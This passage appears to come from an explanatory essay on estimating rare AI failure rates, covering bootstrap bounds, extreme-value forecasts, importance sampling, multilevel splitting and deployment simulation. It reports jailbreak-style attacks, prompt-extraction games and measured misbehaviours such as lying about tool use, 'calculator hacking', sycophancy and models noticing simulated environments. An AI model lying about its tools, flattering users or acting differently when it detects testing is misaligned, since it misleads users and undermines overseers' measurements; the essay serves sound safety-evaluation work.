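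If the log does contain an attack, the analyst can at least detect the weakness. *Improving Coverage Accuracy of Block Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (2008) proposes a double bootstrap, which redraws each artificial log a second time. The analyst treats the real log's rate as the truth, checks how often the bounds from the artificial logs lie above it, and adjusts the confidence level to correct any shortfall. In the example log, 37% of the artificial logs lack the attack day and give bounds near 1.5 per million, below the real log's rate, so the check would find about 63% coverage. Raising the confidence level wouldn't help, because redrawing a log with ten single failures almost never produces 30 failures.

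### When there are no failures to redraw

If a log contains no failures, every artificial log is also free of failures, and the bootstrap gives an upper bound of zero. Li and colleagues had this problem with Claude Opus 4.7, which broke no rules in 80 runs of their benchmark. The bootstrap interval ran from 0% to 0%, so they reported an exact bound as well:

1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8%

The 8.8% figure is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, and the one-sided bound would be 7.2%. Li and colleagues used 40 scenarios instead of 80 runs because the two versions of a scenario aren't independent. Treating the runs as independent would have lowered the figure to 4.5%. The 8.8% applies to the share of similar scenarios in which the model would fail at least once, not the share of runs that fail. Li and colleagues also say their benchmark can't estimate incident rates in deployment.

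The same calculation works for the days of a deployment log. If the example chatbot had run for 100 days without a failure, the developer could be 95% confident that at most 3% of days would have a failure in the long run. This bound holds however strongly failures cluster within a day, as long as the days are independent. To convert it to a failure rate, the developer has to assume how many failures occur on a day that has any. The bound is 0.3 per million if each such day has one failure, and about 6 per million if each has 20.

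Bootstrap bounds also require caution when there are only a few events. In *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, Sesia and Svetnik (2025) estimate how often cancer patients classified as low-risk have an adverse event. When the classification selects very few patients, such as 15 or fewer, they consider bootstrap bounds unjustified and use bounds that are valid in small samples. The example log has millions of conversations but only 11 bursts, only one of which is large.

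### Bounding bursts instead of failures

A safer approach is to put an exact upper bound on the number of bursts and multiply it by their size. In the previous section, upper bounds of 5.6 attacks and 18.4 single failures per 100 days gave 13 per million.

This method also works when the log contains no attacks. After 100 days without one, the average could still be as high as 3.7 attacks per 100 days, at the same 97.5% confidence. If the developer knows from an earlier log that an attack can cause 20 failures, the upper bound is 3.7 × 20 + 18.4, or about 92 failures per 100 days. The table compares the methods when the true rate is 3 per million.

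| Method | Bound per million, log with one attack | Bound per million, log with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Exact Poisson method | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Subsampling with ten-day stretches | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| One-day blocks, percentile method | 7 | 1.5 |
| Attacks and single failures bounded separately, 20 failures per attack | 13 | 9.2 |

The drawback is that the bound is more than four times the estimated rate, and it falls slowly as the log gets longer. A log of 400 days with four attacks and 40 single failures would have a bound of 6.5 per million.

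Subsampling, also in the table, has broader theoretical guarantees than block resampling. Politis explains that block resampling is valid for an average only if the average is close to normally distributed in long series. When one burst makes up two thirds of the failures, that is a clear sign that the log is too short for the failure rate to be close to normally distributed. Subsampling doesn't need a normal distribution. It computes the failure rate in every short stretch of the real log, then scales the differences from the overall rate to match the length of the full log.

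Subsampling still does badly on the example log. An upper bound depends on how far a log's rate can fall below the long-run average, which subsampling estimates from how far the rates of short stretches fall below the rate of the whole log. Many ten-day stretches have no failures, so their rates are 3 per million below the whole log's rate, the largest gap possible. Scaling this gap to 100 days multiplies it by the square root of 10/100, which gives 0.9 per million and an upper bound of 3.9 per million.

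Bühlmann also mentions Lahiri's result that block resampling becomes valid for data with occasional extreme values if the artificial series are much shorter than the real one. Both guarantees apply to very long logs, and neither method can add an attack that the log doesn't contain.

The assumed burst size can matter even more than the number of bursts. Suppose every attack causes at least ten failures, and the chance that it causes more than s failures is (10/s)^1.5. Half of all attacks would cause fewer than 16 failures, but about one in 90 would cause more than 200, and the average would be 30. The bound for the example log would rise from 13 to 19 per million.

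If the exponent were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the average attack would cause 60 failures and the bound would be 35 per million. We can't tell which exponent is right from the one attack in the log, because attacks with 20 or more failures would be common under either. At an exponent of 1 or below, the average attack size is infinite unless something caps it. A developer who could show that a safeguard stops every attack after 50 failures could use 50 in the calculation and report a bound of about 30 per million, whatever the distribution of smaller attacks.

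## Can failures too rare for the log be forecast from near misses?

The bounds so far depend on the failures in the log. A developer can learn more from the same log by studying near misses, which are conversations that went well but could have gone badly. A language model's output is partly random, so the same input can produce a refusal the first time and a harmful answer the thousandth. If a developer can measure how close each input came to a failure, they may be able to use the closest ones to forecast how bad the worst inputs in a much larger deployment will be.

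### Elicitation probability

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a given input produces the failure when the model answers it again. An input with an elicitation probability of 0.001 will almost always look safe in a log, because the log contains only one answer to it. The failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all inputs. A rate of 3 per million could therefore come from six inputs per million that fail half the time, or from every input failing three times in a million answers.

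Inputs that look safe often have a probability well above zero of eliciting a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of this increase could be grading error, because another model judged the answers. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never failed.

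### A straight line through the worst inputs

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 0.001 has a score of −1.9, 0.5 has 0.4 and 0.9 has 2.3. Scores have no upper or lower limit, so a line extended through them cannot predict a probability above 1.

The forecast relies on a result from extreme-value statistics. Let S(x) be the share of inputs that score above x. The highest of k independent inputs scores below x only if all of them do, which has probability (1 − S(x))^k. For many kinds of data, this probability approaches a Gumbel distribution as k grows:

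(1 − S(x))^k = e^(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the location of the distribution and β its spread. Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that log(1 − S) is almost exactly −S when S is small, gives k × S(x) = e^(−(x − μ)/β). Taking logarithms again gives

log S(x) = −x/β + μ/β − log k

This is a straight line, log S(x) = ax + b, with the negative slope a = −1/β. One input in n scores above x when S(x) = 1/n, so

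score that one input in n exceeds = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in this formula, which is a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version.

The forecast then takes six steps:

1. Draw a test set, say 1,000 inputs, from the same source as the deployment's inputs.
2. Estimate each input's elicitation probability, either by having the model answer it many times or by computing the model's probability of one particular harmful answer.
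3. Convert the probabilities to scores and keep the ten highest.
4. Estimate S for each of the ten from its rank. The highest of 1,000 gets 1/1,001, the second highest 2/1,001, and so on.
5. Fit a straight line to log S against the score by least squares, which gives a and b.
6. Put the number of deployment inputs into the formula for n, and convert the resulting score back with p = e^(−e^(−score)).

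Suppose the worst of 1,000 test inputs fails in one of every 1,000 answers. Its elicitation probability is 0.001, which corresponds to a score of −1.93. If the fitted slope is −2 and the deployment has 100,000 inputs, 100 times as many, the highest score should rise by ln(100)/2 = 4.6/2 = 2.3, to 0.37. That score corresponds to a probability of about 0.5, so the worst input in deployment should fail in about half of its answers.

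The same line implies a failure rate. With a slope of −2, the share of inputs with −log p below y is 0.001 × (y/6.9)². Averaging p over these inputs gives 42 failures per million conversations. Without the near misses, the developer would know only that 1,000 conversations contained no failure, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3,000 per million.

The estimate of 42 is uncertain. Under a standard approximation, the standard error of a slope fitted to ten ranked points is about 45% of the slope. The table shows how the estimate changes if the slope is one standard error higher or lower and the line still passes through the worst input.

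| Slope | Highest elicitation probability in 100,000 inputs | Failure rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 0.90 | 125 |
| −2 | 0.50 | 42 |
| −2.9 | 0.24 | 20 |

### How accurate the forecasts were

Extreme-value theory allows two limiting distributions besides the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel by analogy with scaling laws, under which a language model's prediction error falls predictably as training increases. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts have been.

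The researchers tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. For most of the tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that a model would answer with one particular sentence of instructions, because a single run of the model gives this number exactly. The researchers used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them.

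The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, while the forecast fits a line to the top ten. The forecast's 34% is still well above the 5% expected of a 95% upper bound.

The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If 72% of them missed by less than one order, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. The average absolute error still stayed below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were very small.

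A model can give the same dangerous instructions in many wordings, so the probability of a single sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

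The method also worked for failures that no user was trying to cause. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and had Claude answer multiple-choice questions under each. They then forecast the highest probability that Claude would choose an answer that, for example, gave it more power. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not show how it would act in a real task.

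Measuring an elicitation probability near 0.001 by repeated sampling takes thousands of answers. For the example chatbot, 10,000 answers to each of 1,000 logged inputs would come to 10 million, as many as it gave in all 100 days. The developer can avoid most of this sampling by dropping inputs that seem unlikely to reach the top ten. Most ordinary conversations pose a harder problem, because their elicitation probabilities are probably too small to measure at all. Angell and colleagues used leading questions when they measured how often models flatter users or invent facts, because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of causing either.

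### Where the line goes wrong

The forecast assumes that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Developers can try to ensure this by drawing the test set from the log, as in deployment simulation, but attackers who adapt to the model will break the assumption. Even a small change in traffic can invalidate the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by common measures of overall difference and still have arbitrarily different worst cases if the deployment is large enough.

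Even when the assumption holds, they find several sources of error, including noise from fitting a line to a few scores. The noise has the same distribution for every model apart from scale, and with ten scores it makes forecasts somewhat too high on average. A different formula for the ranks can remove this bias but not the random variation in the forecasts.

Curvature is another source of error. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than a straight line among rarer inputs, and too low if they rise faster. It is also too low if the deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of input missing from the test set.

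In the example log, a test set could easily miss such inputs. Suppose 40 of the 10 million conversations used the attack that spread on one day, and half of them failed. A random test set of 1,000 conversations would have a 99.6% chance of containing none of the 40, and even one of 100,000 would have a 67% chance. The developer would then fit the line to ordinary near misses, which may reveal nothing about the attack. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can solve this if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

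They tested eleven open models on user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A reply counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size. This was a hard test of the method, since 44 prompts is less than half the smallest test set that Jones and colleagues used and each figure comes from the worst deployment size.

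For one of the models, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a similar offensive-word score for ten times as many prompts as they tested. The forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 25,000. They suspect that the score has a ceiling and the line continues past it. A developer can't turn the forecast into an upper bound by adding a fixed margin, because the size and direction of the error can change from one test to another.

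### Retraining a model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large stand-in for deployment, and adjust the model to reduce forecast error. Their main version also blocks any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising an input's risk.

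One experiment used a game in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that the researchers had optimised against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none. Retraining cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to keep the secret, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both retraining and direct training made leaks far less likely.

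In the first attempt on WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved, but the models stopped giving usable replies and often produced only asterisks. The penalty meant to keep their behaviour normal applied to the wrong word of the output. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence for the method. A version that changes the model as little as possible left 79 of 80 ordinary replies normal. It cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error in orders of magnitude fell by a bit less than half.

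The method needs scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs during training, and it has been tested only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It also trains the model to lower its measured risk, so the model could learn to fail in ways the measure misses. In the password game, for instance, the score covered only the first word of the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

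### Importance sampling

A developer can also go looking for dangerous inputs, then correct for having looked. This is importance sampling. Let u(x) be how often input x occurs in real use, and v(x) how often the tester draws it. The failure rate in real use is the average, over the tester's draws, of

[u(x)/v(x)] × failure(x)

where failure(x) is 1 if the model fails and 0 otherwise. This is the same correction as in two-stage sampling, where a failure found in a 5% audit counted as 20.

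In the example, the attack appears in 40 of 10 million conversations, or 1 in 250,000. If the tester makes 1,000 draws and takes half of them from the attack, about 250 of those 500 would fail, each with a weight of (1/250,000)/(1/2), or 8 per million. Adding up the weights and dividing by 1,000 gives 2 failures per million, which is the attack's true contribution, with a standard error of about 5%. A thousand random conversations from the log would almost certainly contain no failures.

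But the log's rate is 3 per million, because it also includes ten single failures by other methods. If the tester draws only the attack, the estimate can never include them. The formula is correct on average only if every input that can fail has some chance of being drawn. Even if the other 500 draws are ordinary conversations, there is only about a 0.05% chance that one of them fails, so almost all estimates would miss these failures and be too low. If one did fail, it would have a weight of 2 and add 2,000 per million to the estimate.

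The tester also has to know u(x), which is very uncertain here because all 40 conversations came from a single burst.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling where they could check the answers. They estimated how often a chosen word would be the top prediction of each of three tiny language models given artificial inputs. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using about 4 billion random inputs per model and type of input. Each method was limited to about 65,000 model runs. Two versions of importance sampling, which search for inputs that make the chosen word more likely, did better than two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity.

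If the search finds no input that triggers the output, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in a real deployment.

Some failures may be impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that nobody can practically run backwards. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but the output's probability can be estimated by treating the hash as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each were active 1% of the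 time, the probability would be 10^−40. That calculation assumes the features are independent, which would be a serious mistake if one unusual input could activate all of them. When the proposal came out, its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

### Sampling rare answers to one input

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, and sample answers from the copy. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. With 500 samples, they could estimate the probability of a harmful answer when it was around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers sampled from the original model would have about a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

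This method could greatly reduce the sampling needed for the forecast by Jones and colleagues, since its results matched those of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 directly sampled answers contained no failure, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a related approach from statistical physics. They sample from several versions of a model's output distribution, each tilted further towards the rare behaviour, and combine the results using weights that correct for the tilting. They used this method to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They suggest making such estimates for a few prompts, then using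 the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues to extrapolate to a whole deployment.

Small changes in wording can affect a failure estimate more than sampling error. Angell and colleagues had the chatbot Grok 3 reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to break a model's safeguards. Rewording one request raised the estimated elicitation probability for the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to an exact wording, and a developer who tests one version of each request can badly misjudge the risk from users who phrase it differently.

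The same data gave accurate forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among unseen requests. But the researchers split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, using 30% for testing and 70% as the deployment. Each original request had 25 versions, so nearly every request in the deployment set had another version of the same original in the test set. The result is therefore good evidence that the forecasts work for new wordings of known requests, but only weak evidence that they work for new kinds of request.

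### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Multilevel splitting estimates a rare failure rate in stages, using increasingly serious near misses. For example, five stages with a probability of 0.1 each and a last one with a probability of 0.3 give a failure rate of 3 per million. The tester scores a random sample of inputs by how close each comes to a failure and keeps the top tenth. Random variations of these inputs refill the sample, provided they still score above the cutoff for the top tenth and occur about as often as they would in real use. The tester then raises the cutoff and repeats the process until some of the inputs fail. Multiplying the shares that passed each stage gives the failure rate.

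With 20,000 inputs per stage, the example would take about 120,000 runs. Estimating the same rate to within 10% by random sampling would take about 33 million. This reduction depends on how well the score measures closeness to failure. If attacks succeed through a route whose scores don't indicate that failure is close, the tester will discard them in an early stage.

Recent versions differ mainly in what they vary. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) periodically shifts computing effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to become harmful. Parulekar and Liu vary the model's internal activity, which reduces the number of zero estimates, but they have to assume how that activity is distributed in real use. When scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, their method beat the best earlier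 method of this kind on two of three small models and roughly tied on the third. The earlier method did better when scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, because it tends to estimate too high, which may be the preferable error for someone setting a safety limit.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from examples. The researchers first tested the method on a program that reads handwritten digits, where the true failure rate was 4 in 1,000. Their estimates were almost exact, while standard splitting gave 9.6 in 1,000 because its cutoffs were too loose. They then applied SCARCE to attacks on Llama-3.1-8B in which another model rewrote a harmful request for up to 20 turns. They computed the score from the internal activity of the model that judged the answers. The estimates differed by 2.6% on average from reference rates that were uncertain by about 28%.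 When the researchers switched to another style of attack without recalibrating, the error rose to about 42%.

SCARCE multiplies the attack success rate by η, the share of users who are attackers, to get a failure rate for all users. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so an η of 1 in 1,000 gives 50 to 250 failures per million, and an η of 1 in 10,000 gives 5 to 25. The person running the analysis chooses η, and the reference rates used the same value, so the 2.6% error doesn't test whether that value is realistic. If one attack in ten succeeded against the example chatbot and each user had one conversation, its rate of 3 failures per million would imply 30 attackers per million users, a figure nobody could have known without the log.

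SCARCE also guarantees that, under its assumptions, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being less than 20 times the true probability. This guarantee, which SCARCE calls an upper envelope, limits only overestimates. An estimate of 60 per million would support a claim that the true rate is above 3 per million, but the guarantee would still hold if the true rate were 6,000 per million.

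## What does an old model's log say about a new model?

An update shortens the part of the log that describes the current model. Suppose the developer replaced the example chatbot's model after day 80. Only the last 20 days, with 2 million conversations, would describe the new model. Even if none of these had failed, the 95% upper bound on the new model's failure rate would be 1.5 per million, compared with 0.3 per million for 10 million conversations without a failure.

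The developer also loses evidence about bursts. For 100 days with ten single failures and no attack, bounding attacks and single failures separately gave a bound of 9.2 per million. For 20 days with two single failures and no attack, the same method gives about 40 per million, because 20 days without an attack are compatible with an average of one attack every five or six days.

### Pooling or splitting the log

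A developer who pools the logs from both versions has a larger sample, but the resulting upper bound may describe an average failure rate that no current system has. Suppose the old model failed 8 times in 8 million conversations and the new one failed 22 times in 2 million. The pooled log has 30 failures in 10 million conversations, the same as the example log, and an upper bound of 4.1 per million. From its own log alone, the new model has an estimated rate of 11 per million and an upper bound of 15.7.

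When failures are rare, a statistical test can miss a large difference between two versions, so pooling their logs unless a test finds a difference can combine versions with very different failure rates. Suppose the developer knows that the old model's rate was exactly 3 failures per million conversations, and the new model's true rate is 6. In 2 million independent conversations, the new model will fail 12 times on average instead of 6. A test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time needs at least 11 failures to detect the change, and about 35% of logs of this size will have fewer.

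Splitting the logs by version is therefore the safer default, but it throws away most of the evidence. The developer can recover some of it in two main ways. One is to have the new model answer the old conversations. The other is to argue that the new model is probably no worse than the old one and work out what that implies about its failure rate.

### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation keeps the logged conversations and changes the model. The fullest test so far comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI. The method has five steps:

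1. Draw user messages at random from the old model's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each category of misbehaviour. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
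5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results.

The simulation replaces only one answer per conversation. The old model wrote the earlier answers, and the user's last message responds to them, so the simulation can't show how users would adapt to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

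The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the other nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool use. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the last answer in each conversation.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the main forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but finished them after the release. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

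### How good the forecasts were

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts that a failure will become more or less common. Deployment simulation did better on this test than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among the categories covered by both methods, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all tracked categories with changes of that size, simulation was right 84% of the time.

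Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties. Every model scored zero on the extremism prompts, although extremist content in real traffic changed by a factor of 2.5 to 18 from one release to the next. In five cases simulation was right and the prompts were wrong, and the opposite never happened. This is good evidence for simulation, though it comes from few cases.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But rates differ so much between categories that any method that gets their rough order right will have a high correlation. GPT-5.4's most common type of failure was almost 150 times as common as its rarest tracked behaviour. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that every rate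 would stay as it was under GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues predicted that simulation would beat this no-change assumption, but their results don't support that. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). In the April version, simulation appeared slightly better on average, partly because the team had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates incorrectly.

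This score depends mostly on common failures. The no-change assumption did better on fabricated facts and simulation did better on lying about tools, and these differences almost cancelled out. Each of these two categories had more than 70 times as much influence on the average as extremist content, so the test provides little evidence about the rarer categories.

Simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. But those 11 were selected because their rates changed, so the no-change assumption was certain to be wrong by at least that factor in each of them. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

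| Category | GPT-5.2's rate per million answers | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 650 | 1,982 | 2,068 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 250 | 159 | 159 |
| Hate | 179 | 251 | 390 |
| Fabricated facts | 2,677 | 1,272 | 3,223 |
| Extremism | 9 | 13 | 46 |
| Calculator hacking | 110 | 17 | 352 |

For lying about tools, the simulation gave advance warning of a threefold increase that the old log could not have revealed.

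The forecasts are estimates, not upper bounds, and for GPT-5.4 they were too low in 12 of the 20 categories. A developer could turn them into upper bounds by multiplying them by a safety factor. A factor of five would have covered 37 of the 38 forecasts that the paper lists in its tables for the three releases. However, this factor was chosen from those same results, so a developer would have to test it on later releases.

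### The largest miss

Only the forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, was off by more than a factor of five. The forecast was 17 per million answers, and the observed rate was 352 per million, about 21 times as high. The old rate of 110 per million would have been a better forecast.

Chance can't explain the gap between the forecast and the observed rate. In the sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast corresponds to about three cases and the observed rate to about 70. The exact 95% upper bound for three cases in 200,000 is 39 per million, a ninth of the observed rate. A confidence bound on a simulated rate accounts for sampling error but not for error from an unrealistic simulation.

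The researchers separated these sources of error with two comparisons. First, they had GPT-5.4 answer its own logged conversations again in a simulated environment and compared the results with its real traffic. The conversations were the same, so any difference came from the simulation. They then had GPT-5.4 answer GPT-5.2's conversations in the same environment and compared the results with those from the first simulation. Only the conversations had changed, so any difference came from them.

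The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment's error multiplies this remaining error, so it must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking forecast. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the simulated answers with different software from the live product, a mismatch it has since corrected.

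A developer can look for such errors before release by having the old model answer its own logged conversations again. If the simulated rate differs from the logged rate by more than chance would explain, the simulation is unrealistic. This check could miss a problem that affects only the new model, such as one with a tool the old model rarely used.

Developers also have to replay an ordinary sample of conversations, because replaying only the failures is misleading. Suppose the example developer replays only the 20 conversations in which the attack succeeded. The attack works half the time, so even the old model would fail in only about ten of them on a second try. If the new model also failed in ten, the developer might wrongly conclude that it was twice as safe. Both models should answer all 40 conversations, including the 20 in which the same attack failed.

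### Uncertainty and variation over time

The error bars on the published rates show one standard error, calculated as if every answer were independent. Even if they were, a bar would contain the true rate only about 68% of the time. If one user caused many failures, the bars should be wider, but the researchers had no account identifiers, so they couldn't group failures by user.

Rates also changed while a model was in use. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week within a model than between releases, but in the categories that varied most, the differences between releases were larger. The researchers caution that OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during these periods, which could explain some of the weekly variation. Either way, a log split by version may still not be stationary. They suggest sampling conversations from the most recent traffic, which may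 reduce errors from changes in what users ask.

### Agents, outside researchers and very rare failures

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change the systems they work on. If a new model deletes a file that the old model left alone, the logged tool responses no longer match the state of the system. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict.

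Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the imitating model had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI later warned that a model can still detect that its environment is artificial from inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, which could change its behaviour and make the forecast wrong.

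People outside the company can't use its logs, so the researchers also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a category 63.9% of the time. An outsider could use them to look for large differences between models, but not to set a precise limit.

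None of these results concern failures as rare as those in the example log. The rarest of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 occurred at 22 per million, about seven times the example rate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%, and a 95% chance would take 30 million conversations.

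The search for new kinds of failure has a similar limit. The researchers found no new kind in about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations. They assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, they could rule out new kinds with rates above about 29 per million. A new kind with a rate of 3 per million would have appeared about twice, so the audit might have missed it.

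### Changes that a version name can hide

To split a log by version, an analyst must know when the version changed, and the model's name may not show it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, all of which affected answers while the model names stayed the same. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The third was a compiler bug that interfered with how the model chose its next word.

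The routing fault began on 5 August 2025 and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic described a loss of quality and didn't report more harmful answers. But suppose a similar fault hit the example chatbot, and misrouted conversations failed ten times as often as others. The average failure rate would rise from 3 to 3.2 per million with 0.8% of traffic misrouted, and to 7.3 per million with 16%. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again. Any resulting failures would cluster by user.

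Anthropic's regular evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to find the cause.

Developers also change models deliberately without changing the name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. One of them, in April 2025, caused the model to flatter users and encourage their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and didn't actively announce it. Its pre-release tests looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. In less than a week, people using "GPT-4o" could have talked to the old model, the updated model, the updated model with new instructions, and the old model again.

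The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in its coding product, which are the last three in the table.

| Product | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | New training made the model more sycophantic | 24 to 29 April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025, with fixes from 4 September |
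| Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | A server setting corrupted some answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 |
| Claude Code | The default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code | A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
| Claude Code | A new instruction told the model to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 |

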